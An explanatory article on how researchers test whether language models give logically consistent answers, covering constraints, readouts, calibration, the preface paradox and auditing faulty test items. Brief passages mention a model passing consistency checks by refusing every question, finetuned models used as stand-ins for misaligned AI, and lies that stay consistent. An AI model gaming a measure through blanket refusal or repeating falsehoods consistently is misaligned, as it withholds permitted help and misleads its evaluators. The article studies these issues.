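# Measuring belief consistency in language models

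## What a consistency test measures

A consistency test can find errors in a language model's answers without the tester knowing the right ones. The tester asks several logically related questions and checks whether the model's answers can all be true together. Two questions are enough. If the model answers yes when asked whether a claim is true, and yes again when asked whether the same claim is false, one of those answers is wrong. The tester can see this without knowing the subject, but the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong.

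Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the pattern with the food additive MSG. The model agrees with a user who suggests that MSG is safe, and also with another who suggests that it is harmful. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, for the opposite inconsistency, which is rejecting both a claim and its negation. They gave the model short texts and told it that exactly one of three labels applied to each. For every label, they asked whether it was the right one and, separately, whether it was not. The model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

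### The general rule

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put all such tests into one form. Write f(x) for the model's answer to the input x. If the inputs stand in some relation P, then the true answers must stand in some relation Q, and a consistent model's answers must do so too:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ))

In the yes/no case, P is "the second question negates the first" and Q is "exactly one of the two answers is yes". Fluri and colleagues also give an example with probabilities. Before the 2026 World Cup, a consistent forecaster who put 50% on Argentina winning had to put at least 50% on Argentina surviving the group stage, because a team must survive the group stage to win.

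The proof that a violation means an error is one step long. The true answers satisfy Q. The model's answers do not. So the two lists of answers differ somewhere, and the model has erred at least once. (With probabilities "erred" needs a looser reading, since a forecast of 50% is neither true nor false of a single tournament. What the violation rules out there is that all the numbers come from one probability distribution.)

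Consistency is a claim about every set of inputs that satisfies P, so one counterexample refutes it. Passing tests cannot prove it, because a language model accepts any text as input and a tester can try only a few. If a model passes on 300 randomly drawn questions in a row, its violation rate on questions of that kind is unlikely to be above about 1%, but its rate on other kinds remains unknown. Fluri and colleagues note that proving consistency is hard for most properties, and they warn that passing simple checks does not justify absolute trust in a model. A model can even pass by declining every question, since it then never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues list such overcautious behaviour among the degenerate ways to satisfy a consistency measure.

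Consistency testing is older than language models. Fluri and colleagues trace their method to metamorphic testing in software engineering. When programmers do not know what a program should output for one input, they run it on several inputs and check whether the outputs are related in the expected way.

### The parts of a test

A **prompt** is the text that the model receives. For chat systems, OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, describes the input as the list of messages in the conversation so far, which can include a developer's instructions. The same question with different instructions is therefore a different prompt.

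The model writes its answer in **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability, the **token probability**, to every possible next token, and the software randomly picks one according to these probabilities. This is called **sampling**, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. When the **temperature** setting is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often.

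Much of the older literature assumes that testers can set the temperature, but many current models no longer allow this. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for users of a web programming framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward return an error if temperature is set, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Token probabilities are also harder to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rules them out for reasoning models, but still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Testers who cannot lower the temperature to reduce randomness have to measure the randomness instead.

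In these tests, a **belief** is the answer or probability that a model gives to a claim when asked in a stated way. The term implies nothing about inner states. The **readout** is the procedure that produces the belief. The tester may take the written yes or no, look up the token probability of "yes", ask the model to state a number, or train a classifier on the model's internal activity. A **constraint** is a rule about which combinations of answers cannot all be correct (Q, in the notation above), and a **violation** is a set of answers that breaks one. The **violation rate** is the number of violations divided by the number of constraints that applied. Pres and colleagues write the general rule as a score that is 0 when the rule holds and −1 when it fails. A rule of the form "if P then Q" also holds whenever P is false, so if constraints that didn't apply were counted, adding unrelated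 questions to a test would improve the result.

When answers are free text, a **judge**, usually another language model, classifies each pair of answers as agreeing, contradictory or neither. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), for example, the judge compares a model's answer to a question with its answer to the negated question to check whether the model has repeated itself.

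The score depends on all these parts as well as on the model. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make this point for probabilities in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A violation shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the readout misreports them, or both, but the tester can't tell which from the violation alone. The one-step proof above is sound only for the answers as recorded, and only if P held.

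### Varying the question and repeating it

Researchers use the term "consistency test" for two quite different experiments. In one, they vary the question by negating it, rewording it or asking about something it implies. In the other, they send exactly the same prompt many times and compare the answers. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) calls these input-based and output-based sampling.

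A model can score perfectly on repetition tests and still do terribly on negation tests. For example, a model that answers yes to everything gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated, but it also says yes to both a statement and its negation in every pair.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran the repetition experiment on 175 questions, 20 times each. A judge sorted the 20 answers to each question into mutually incompatible positions. GPT-4.1 gave a single position on who it was, while a version that other researchers had finetuned (trained further) on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. The unmodified commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and each gave a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

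Despite these reassuring numbers, Graham and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that the commercial models are coherent. They chose short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers so that the test would detect only glaring failures. They did this because answers can vary even when a model is not incoherent. A question may have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the options but still have to choose one. Novikova and colleagues add that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by making the model produce tokens it normally wouldn't.

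Variation between repeats, or **sampling noise**, also affects tests that vary the question, since two linked answers may contradict each other only by chance. A tester therefore needs some repetition even when the goal is to measure contradictions between different questions.

### Accuracy, calibration and majority voting

**Accuracy** is the share of answers that are correct, and it requires an answer key. Consistency does not, and it constrains accuracy only loosely. In a violated negation pair exactly one of the two answers is right. In a consistent pair both are right or both are wrong. So if a share v of the pairs are violations, accuracy on those questions lies somewhere between v/2 and 1 − v/2. For the Qwen model of Li and colleagues, the 196 double rejections guarantee at least 196 wrong answers out of 960, about 20%, and nobody has to look at a single correct label to know it. (The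 count does rely on the stipulation that one label applies to each text, and human annotators disagreed about many of these texts.)

When v is zero, the bound runs from 0 to 1, so a model with a perfect score on negation pairs can be right about everything or wrong about everything. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied concepts more consistently were also more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, after controlling for benchmark performance.

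A model is **calibrated** if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. Measuring calibration also requires an answer key, and calibration is a property of averages over many claims. **Coherence** is consistency among the probabilities that a model gives to related claims about one case. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns 0.7 to the statement that a claim has support and 0.6 to the opposite statement about the same case. Someone who took these as fair prices for two tickets, each paying $1 if its statement is true, would pay $1.30 and collect $1 whichever statement was true.

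A well-calibrated model can still be inconsistent. Matta and colleagues consider a confidence function that always returns the model's overall accuracy, say 0.8, for any answer to any question. Its calibration error is zero, but it gives 0.8 to each of two rival answers to the same question, which adds up to 1.6. They also found inconsistency in a real model. When they compared two-step questions with the easier question that remains after someone supplies the first step, a Qwen reasoning model had lower confidence on the easier one in 31% of cases. They estimated confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, so some of that 31% may reflect the assumption that sampling frequencies track belief. A model can also be coherent but very badly calibrated, for example if it gives 0.9 to a thousand falsehoods and 0.1 to their negations.

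In most of the literature, **self-consistency** is the name of a technique for getting better answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, defines it as a majority vote, which means sampling many chains of reasoning for one question and keeping the most frequent final answer. The original experiments, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), drew 40 outputs per question. The idea is that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the technique raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

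However, the vote treats each question separately, so it can remove noise without removing contradictions. If 25 of 40 samples affirm a claim and 25 of 40 affirm its negation, the vote returns yes for both.

"Self-consistency" can refer to different experiments, so readers have to check which one is meant. Pres and colleagues use the term for the coherence of a model's behaviour across different inputs, whereas the voting technique of the same name repeats a single input. Fluri and colleagues call a model "self-inconsistent" when repeated calls with the same input break the consistency rule.

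### No shared definition

Novikova and colleagues reviewed work on language models from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency and no standard way to assess it. Some researchers wrote a definition to fit their own study, some used a very broad one, and some gave none. The definitions sometimes contradicted each other.

Novikova and colleagues sort the kinds of consistency they found into two groups, logical and informal. The logical group covers negation, symmetry (swapping two inputs should not change the verdict), transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z) and giving the same answer to inputs that mean the same thing. The informal group includes holding to the same moral values across situations and "factual consistency", which in research on summarisation means that a summary agrees with its source document. Testing factual consistency in this sense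 does not involve the model's other answers. A consistency test as defined at the start belongs to the logical group.

Metrics vary as much as definitions. Most of the studies in the review score pairs of outputs for similarity or contradiction and average the results, but the scoring ranges from matching words to comparing meanings, and test sets range from a few hundred samples to tens of thousands. The review is a short workshop paper and a year old, but newer work has not settled on a common metric either, and its results can't be converted from one metric to another. Graham and colleagues report the entropy of a set of positions, Li and colleagues report the average distance from the sum that probability theory requires, and Matta and colleagues report several measures, including the share of inequalities violated.

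Consistency research is not unusual in lacking an agreed definition of what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, classified the definition of the phenomenon being studied as contested in 225 cases, widely agreed in 203 and missing in 27.

### Who runs these tests

Consistency tests are most obviously useful to evaluators who have no answer key. Fluri and colleagues considered models that outperform every human who might check them, and chose chess engines as an existing example. They also included forecasts, where the right answer is known too late, and legal decisions, where it may never be known. If a court jails a suspect, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have reoffended on release. People who build automated systems have a more practical reason to use the tests. Li and colleagues point out that if software acts whenever a probability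 passes a threshold, an incoherent model makes the action depend on whether someone phrased the question positively or negatively.

Other researchers test consistency to see whether an answer is stable enough to attribute to the model. Graham and colleagues studied finetuned models that safety researchers use as stand-ins for misaligned AI. Saying that such a model "has" a harmful goal assumes that the goal would appear again in the next sample. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of views, each with a probability, and uses consistency across contexts to estimate how strongly the model supports a given answer.

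The most ambitious use of consistency tests is to assess honesty. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the tests could help detect lies, on the assumption that consistent answers are easier to give when they are true. But a model that consistently repeated one falsehood would pass.

Consistency tests follow roughly the same order whatever their purpose. The tester chooses the relations and checks that they hold, removes ambiguous questions, and decides how to treat abstentions, which are responses that don't commit to an answer. Next, they choose a readout, judge contradictions, estimate how much of the score is sampling noise, and obtain a human baseline for comparison. After deciding whether to draw questions at random or search for contradictions, the tester scores each relation and then the whole set of beliefs. If an answer key exists, they compare consistency with accuracy before concluding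 what the score establishes.

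## Choosing the relations and checking that they hold

If a constraint is false for some of the questions in a test, a model can break it by answering every question correctly, and the tester will wrongly record an error. So besides choosing relations that expose the errors they care about, testers have to check that each relation holds for the questions they wrote.

### The main relation types

In the table, f(A) is the model's yes-or-no answer to claim A, and p(A) is the probability it gives to A. The last column lists ways a model could satisfy each rule without knowing anything about the subject.

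| Relation | Rule | Example | What passes without knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | f(A) = f(A′) | The show premiered on NBC / originally aired on NBC | Any constant answer |
| Negation | Exactly one yes; p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | An albatross is a bird / is not a bird | "Yes unless the sentence contains *not*"; 50% for everything |
| Implication | Yes to A requires yes to B; p(A) ≤ p(B) | It is a bird / it is an animal | Any constant answer |
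| Symmetry | f(a R b) = f(b R a) | Greece borders Albania / Albania borders Greece | Any constant answer |
| Transitivity | Yes to a R b and to b R c requires yes to a R c | Oslo is north of Rome, Rome of Tunis, so Oslo of Tunis | Any constant answer |
| Mutual exclusion | At most one yes; probabilities sum to at most 1 (exactly one yes and a sum of 1 if the list is complete) | She was born in Lyon / in Turin / elsewhere | Always no, if the list is incomplete; 1/n for each of n options |
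| Conjunction and disjunction | p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B); p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) | Rain tomorrow / wind / both / either | Any constant probability |
| Monotonicity over time | p(by the earlier date) ≤ p(by the later date) | People land on Mars before 2035 / before 2045 | Any constant answer |

A model that says yes to everything fails only negation and mutual exclusion. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found score patterns suggesting that some models default to yes regardless of the logic. A model that assigns 50% to every statement also passes negation. It fails only when the tester lists three or more mutually exclusive options, because the total is then at least 150%.

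A more sophisticated strategy that ignores what the claims say is to spread probability evenly over the options in each question. It passes negation and mutual exclusion when the tester checks them separately. The tester can detect it by using the same claim in both checks. If the model gives "the match ends in a draw" 50% when the other option is its negation, and 33% when the other options are a win for either side, the two numbers can't both be its probability of a draw.

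Paraphrase and symmetry tests detect answers that depend on wording or word order. Some relations look symmetric but aren't. For example, if Kim is Robin's brother, Robin may be Kim's sister. Transitivity tests detect circular comparisons, such as A heavier than B, B heavier than C, and C heavier than A. These tests are valid for "heavier than" but not for "near" or "a friend of". "Part of" is a borderline case, because a finger is part of a violinist and a violinist is part of an orchestra, but hardly anyone would call the finger part of the orchestra.

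Implication tests check whether a model that accepts a claim also accepts what follows from it. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) used the rule that an animal is not a virus. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, violated this rule by classifying the albatross as a virus.

The direction of an implication is easy to get wrong, even for specialists. Every organism is a living thing, so anything that is not a living thing is not an organism. Calanzone and colleagues report that Llama 2 violated this reversed rule because it rejected "an albatross is not a living thing" and accepted "an albatross is not an organism". But these answers satisfy the rule, which applies only when a model accepts its condition, and Llama 2 rejected the condition. The model had also accepted that an albatross is an organism, which contradicts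 its second answer, but that is a violation of negation. *BeliefBank* (2021), which built a store of a model's beliefs and constraints on them, counts only constraints whose condition the model accepts, so this pair would not have entered its score.

Negation tests check whether the word "not" affects a model's answer, and they also work with open questions. A model asked to name a city in France and then a city outside France must give two different names, however many right answers each question has. In this kind of test, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found that models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. It also found that models could pass for the wrong reason, because they often fell back on a favourite answer under negation. This counted as a success unless the favourite was the answer they had to reject.

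Mutual exclusion tests detect when a model supports two or more rival answers, but they fail when the options overlap. For example, two different cities cannot both be someone's birthplace, but a city and its country can.

Conjunction and disjunction tests are of little use unless the model gives probabilities, and they work best on questions that are still open. If a fact is settled, a well-informed model can satisfy every rule in the table by correctly answering 0 or 1. This is a good reason to use claims with indeterminate truth values, as Freedman and Toni (2025) did for their dataset in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They conclude that the models of the time could not represent probabilistic beliefs coherently.

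Monotonicity tests suit forecasts because the tester can find an error years before the event. The typical flaw in these tests is confusing an event with a state. A country is at least as likely to leave a treaty by 2035 as by 2030, but it may be less likely to be outside the treaty in 2035 than in 2030, because it could rejoin.

### Paraphrases and the one-answer restriction

The paraphrase rule assumes that the two wordings mean the same thing and that the question has a single right answer. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) shows how much work it takes to ensure both. It introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns, such as "X was born in Y", for 38 relations. The study tested BERT and related models, which predate chatbots and fill in a gap in a sentence. The tester inserted a subject, left the object blank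 and compared the model's answers across wordings.

Elazar and colleagues used **quasi-paraphrases**, which are looser than strict paraphrases: "X is native to Y" can replace "X was born in Y", for example. They took one pattern per relation from an existing collection and added the correct rewordings from an automatically generated set. Then they searched Wikipedia for more patterns and wrote some themselves. Two more experts corrected the list and removed any patterns they could not agree on.

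They then showed graduate students 156 of the paraphrase pairs, mixed with 61 control pairs that were not paraphrases. The students agreed with the intended label on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because only one annotator labeled each pair and annotators took a second look wherever they disagreed with the researchers. The researchers also inspected the disagreements and fixed many further problems.

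They left relations that allow several right answers out of the consistency score. When they asked BERT-large in three different wordings which country borders Albania, it answered Greece, Turkey and Kosovo. Turkey is wrong, but Greece and Kosovo are both right, so giving both is not a contradiction. They used a separate measure, which they called determinism, for the seven relations of this kind, and kept the other 31, which have one answer per subject, in the consistency score.

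A subject with n patterns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and the consistency score is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over relations. The researchers restricted the model to a list of candidate answers for each relation, which makes agreement easier. BERT-large scored 61.1% overall, with 92% on capital cities and 44% on ownership. A baseline that always gave the relation's most common answer scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy.

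Training can produce this kind of empty consistency. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base for consistency without the ordinary language-modelling objective, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8% and accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they kept that objective, both improved, though by much less.

Pairwise scoring also increases the effect of a bad paraphrase. A relation with eight patterns has 28 pairs, and one pattern that shifts the meaning spoils seven of them. If 4.5% of rewordings were faulty (the share the students disputed), about 8% of the pairs would be.

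Another standard requires a rewording to preserve the right answer, but not necessarily the exact meaning. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, used it for reasoning problems in which new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion. Their rewordings had to keep the correct label, avoid contradicting the context and fit the situation described. One problem concerns whether it is okay to cancel a job interview, and the new information is that you are too lazy to get out of bed. "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" is an acceptable rewording. Saying that you feel too sick to get up is not, presumably because illness, unlike laziness, is a decent excuse. Srikanth and colleagues had people validate the whole dataset, including 7,782 human-written rewordings. Their standard is clear,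 but it can't be applied without an answer key, and consistency tests are most useful when there isn't one.

### Rules that look logical and are false

**Generics** are statements like "birds fly", which most people accept even though penguins don't fly. If a tester turns one into the rule "if it is a bird, it can fly", a model that answers correctly about penguins will violate it. Calanzone and colleagues use the rule that if an albatross is a bird, it can fly, and they expect a model trained on it to infer "correctly" that a cockerel can fly. A cockerel can only flutter up to a perch, so a careful respondent might well say that it can't fly.

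*BeliefBank* acknowledges the problem by attaching penalties to its rules. "If X is a dog, X has a tail" has a penalty of 0.8, presumably because some dogs have no tail. However, the paper's consistency score counts every violation equally, so a correct answer about a tailless dog lowers the score as much as a flat contradiction.

Models also have trouble with generics. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) found that all the models it tested agreed less with a generic statement such as "birds fly" after seeing an exception such as "penguins do not fly", whereas people would keep believing it. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that models drew sensible default conclusions from generics in 59% to 87% of cases, but correctly denied that the conclusion followed with certainty in only 25% to 61%. One explanation it offers is that models treat generics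 as universal statements. A test built on generic rules would give a model credit for this mistake.

Negated questions can be ambiguous. Llama 2 answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?", which Calanzone and colleagues count as a contradiction. But the second question is a leading one. Someone who answers yes to "Is it not a lovely day?" means that the day is lovely, so the model may have meant that an albatross is an organism. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) avoids this ambiguity by asking whether a quoted statement is true or false, which puts the "not" inside the statement and gives "true" only one meaning.

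A drawback of the quoted form is that answering "false" to a negated statement creates a double negative. Testers also make mistakes when they simplify double negatives. For example, "she is not unhappy" does not mean that she is happy, since she may be neither. They make a similar mistake when they negate "all swans are white" as "no swans are white" instead of "not all swans are white". A model can then correctly reject both the original statement and its supposed negation.

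Inserting "not" can also reverse an implication. Owning a poodle implies owning a dog, but someone without a poodle may still own another dog. The valid negated rule is that someone without a dog has no poodle. A program that generates constraints by adding "not" to both halves of a rule will therefore produce false ones. *ScoNe* (2023), a benchmark of such cases, shows that counting negations is not enough to determine the direction of an implication. "The players who did not score did not have a ball" contains two negations, but only the second applies to "ball", so the sentence still implies that they had no baseball.

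A negation pair also fails when both questions presuppose something false. If a minister never resigned, the best answer is no to both "Did her resignation calm the markets?" and "Did her resignation fail to calm them?". Answers can also appear contradictory when a question has several readings, or when a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, has inferred a constraint wrongly.

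### The preface paradox

Suppose a model says yes to each of twenty claims and no when asked whether all twenty are true. At least one of the 21 answers must be wrong, but a coherent respondent can still give all of them.

Suppose a respondent gives each of twenty independent claims a probability of 0.95. The probability that all twenty are true is then 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A respondent who says yes above 50% and no below it will affirm each claim but deny that all twenty are true. This is a version of the preface paradox, described by the philosopher David Makinson in 1965, in which an author believes every statement in her book but, having found errors in her earlier books, writes in the preface that this one surely contains some.

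The inconsistent answers also minimize the expected number of errors. Affirming the twenty claims gives one expected error (20 × 0.05). Denying their conjunction adds 0.36, for a total of 1.36. Affirming it adds 0.64, and the resulting total of 1.64 is the lowest for any consistent set of answers.

Philosophers disagree about whether the author is being rational. The dispute starts from the Lockean thesis, that it is rational to believe a claim when its probability exceeds some threshold. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, describes the challenge this thesis faces from the preface paradox and the related lottery paradox, in which each ticket will very probably lose although one must win. If rational belief is closed under conjunction, meaning that whoever believes A and believes B must also believe "A and B", then a probability threshold alone cannot define it.

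The case for closure under conjunction is that people reason by combining beliefs. An argument with three premises is of little use to someone who may believe each premise without believing them together. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) reports a reply from Richard Foley, who separates an agent's beliefs from deductive reasoning. Beliefs need not be closed under conjunction, he argues, but a deduction must be once someone has adopted its premises. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) sets the philosophical arguments aside, but points out that giving a conjunction a lower probability than its parts is not paradoxical.

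According to *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013), John Pollock would keep the belief in every statement and drop the belief that one of them is wrong, since the statements could all be true. The paper objects that this ignores how probable it is that the beliefs are inconsistent. The objection seems right for a forecaster with a known error rate, since following Pollock would mean disregarding good evidence about their own record.

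*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) works out the conditions under which beliefs defined by a probability threshold are deductively closed. But a tester who records only yes and no answers can't tell whether those conditions hold. The conjunction rule is unsafe even for two claims, because two independent claims, each with probability 0.6, have a conjunction with probability 0.36.

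The tester can avoid the dispute by using the parts of the relation that both sides accept. A yes to "A and B" requires a yes to A and a yes to B. For probabilities, the bounds in the table apply. If two claims are each at 0.95, their conjunction must be at least 0.90. For twenty such claims the lower bound is zero, so any value from 0 to 0.95 is coherent. The figure of 0.36 is required only if the respondent takes the claims to be independent. To test closure itself, the tester can follow Foley's distinction and ask the model to assume that all the claims are true before asking what follows.

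### Coherence norms for language models

Even if a constraint is valid, a model that breaks it may not have failed at something it ought to do. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being arational, like a toaster, to which norms of rationality do not apply.

A logical norm forbids believing both a claim and its negation, and a probabilistic norm requires degrees of belief to be coherent.

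Hofweber and colleagues argue that neither norm applies in general to a model trained only to predict text. Its task is to reproduce its training data, and internet text contains contradictions, unlike the world humans learn from. The norms begin to apply when developers finetune a model for truthfulness, for instance by having people rate its answers and training it towards the highly rated ones, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. They concede that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so this training may be too loosely tied to truth to support the argument.

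For the probabilistic norm, they rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. He proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. Inaccuracy here is measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between the probabilities and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). If a respondent gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it is false. Changing the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, lowers the scores to 0.405 and 0.605, so the coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases.

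Even if the norms do apply, contradictions in a finetuned model's answers are hard to interpret. The model has learned from contradictory text and from rewards for truthfulness, so a contradiction may reflect either a failure of rationality or faithful learning from the text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest controlling the coherence of the training data to tell these apart. A later revision of *Are language models rational?* mentions an experiment of this kind on partly synthetic data, in which the model's probabilities appeared to track the incoherence of its training data. It presents this result as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms are effective, though it reports that current methods for changing a model's beliefs fall far short of ideal updating.

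Others attack the argument's assumptions without addressing the paper itself. Heinzelmann (2024), in *Rationality is not coherence*, argues against the popular view that being rational means fulfilling coherence norms, for people as much as for machines. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of belief but call the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have them, they add, the usual measuring techniques may not track them, in which case most published claims about a model's confidence would be false. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), however, judges beliefs by how well they predict a model's decisions, and finds that the probabilities a model states are relatively good measurements, especially for highly capable models.

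Testers can find errors without settling whether norms of rationality apply to language models. The proof that a violation contains a wrong answer uses only the answers and the constraint, so it holds for any system that answers yes or no. The norms matter when someone calls the model irrational. For example, the BERT models tested in ParaRel had learned only from text, so on Hofweber and colleagues' view, their contradictions made them a flawed source of facts but not irrational.

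### What invalid constraints cost

A few bad constraints can account for most of the violations in a test. Let q be the share of constraints that are invalid, b the rate at which a coherent respondent breaks those, and v the true violation rate on the valid ones. The observed rate is

(1 − q) × v + q × b

Suppose that 8% of the constraints are invalid and that a coherent respondent breaks 70% of those. (It does not break all of them because two questions that differ in meaning can still have the same answer.) If the true violation rate is 4%, the valid constraints add 0.92 × 4% ≈ 3.7 percentage points to the measured rate, and the invalid ones add 0.08 × 70% = 5.6. The measured rate is then about 9.3%, more than double the true rate, and about 60% of the flagged violations are false.

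These inputs are invented, but 8% is about the share of faulty pairs calculated above for a ParaRel relation with eight patterns, and ParaRel was built more carefully than most testers have the resources to match.

Invalid constraints can also reverse a ranking. A second model with a true violation rate of 6% might treat generics as universal and so break only 20% of the invalid constraints. Its observed rate would be about 7.1%, which is better than the first model's even though the second model contradicts itself more often.

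The effect gets worse as models improve. When v falls to 1% and the constraints stay the same, the observed rate is still about 6.5%, and 86% of the flags are false.

### An audit of the constraints

The following procedure takes a few days of human labelling for a typical test, and nearly all of that work can be reused for new models.

1. **State the partition in the question.** If the constraint assumes that exactly one of three labels applies, the prompt should say so, as it did in the Qwen experiment on labelled texts. The same goes for dates, definitions and presupposed facts. This turns many doubtful constraints into valid ones at no cost.
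2. **Have people label a random sample of constraints.** They see the questions and the combination of answers that the rule forbids, and say whether those answers could all be correct. They should not see the model's answers. Two people should label each item independently, and the sample should include some deliberately broken constraints, to check that the labellers are paying attention.
3. **Audit the flagged cases separately.** Labellers should get them mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which is which, since someone who knows that an item is a "violation" will tend to look for the contradiction.
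4. **Report the invalid share** in the random sample and among the flags, for each relation type, next to the raw and the corrected violation rates.

The random sample alone gives a poor correction. If labellers find 24 invalid constraints among 300, the estimate is 8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 12%. With an observed rate of 9.3% and b at 70%, the formula shows that the true violation rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 5.8% across that interval. The tester would also have to guess b.

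Labelling the flags is much more efficient, because the invalid constraints are concentrated among them. If 60% of 200 randomly chosen flags are invalid, the remaining 40% of the observed 9.3% is about 3.7% of all constraints. Dividing by the valid share of 0.92 gives a true rate of 4%, with an interval of roughly 3.3% to 4.7% if the other figures are exact. The random sample is still needed to estimate the valid share.

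When the audit finds a bad constraint, the tester should remove it for every model, including those that satisfied it. Removing it only where a model failed would leave the passes in the denominator and understate the violation rate. If the labellers often disagree about one relation type, it is usually better to drop that type than to let a majority decide what counts as a contradiction.

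## Ambiguous questions and refusals to answer

Even when every constraint is valid, a tester who records only yes and no can count contradictions that aren't there. Suppose a model is asked whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, then whether Europa is lifeless, and replies both times, "No, I can't confirm that." Both replies are correct, because nobody knows. But a script that reads only the first word records "no" to a claim and "no" to its negation, and counts a violation.

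### Four cases that look alike

In the Europa example the model doesn't know the answer. In the other three cases it may know the subject perfectly well.

A question may have several readings. The answer to "Did Meredith and Derek get married in season 5 of *Grey's Anatomy*?" is yes if an informal wedding counts, but no if only a legal one does, because that happened in season 7. The example comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of ambiguous questions.

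The question may also lack a detail, such as a time, a place or a definition. The answer to "Does the new season of *Family Guy* start in September?" was yes in 2016 and no in 2017.

Finally, the model may decline to answer for policy reasons. Asked whether a tax cut is fair, it replies, "No, I don't take sides on that," and it gives the same reply when asked whether the tax cut is unfair. Both replies accurately describe the model's policy, but they don't express a view on the tax cut.

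*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, uses three headings: the query, the model and human values. A consistency tester needs to split the query heading into ambiguous and incomplete questions, because the first kind is fixed by choosing a reading and the second by adding the missing detail. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks, makes this split. It compares a fully specified task with six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing.

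Questions with several right answers, like the one about Albania's neighbours, are a separate problem. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) had people label which pairs of answers to a question conflict. Dogs, cats and ferrets are compatible answers to the question of which pets can test positive for the COVID-19 virus, but 0.45°C and 0.8°C can't both be the amount of warming caused by greenhouse gases.

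### How common unclear questions are

Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from a benchmark of Google searches and asked crowdworkers to find every plausible answer on Wikipedia and write a more precise question for each one. Over half of the development and test questions had more than one plausible answer. In a sample of 100, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear event (39%), such as a wedding, followed by an unclear property (27%), such as whether a special episode counts towards a season's total.

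Many of these ambiguities became visible only after someone had read up on the subject, so an auditor who only reads the questions will miss them. For example, a question about the release date of the first Harry Potter film has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls this knowledge-dependent ambiguity and separates it from ambiguity that is visible in the question itself.

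Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to find underspecified questions in four standard benchmarks. The model flagged from 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, which has multi-step questions. These shares are rough, since the model correctly classified only 71% of one labelled set and 77% of a smaller, expert-checked one.

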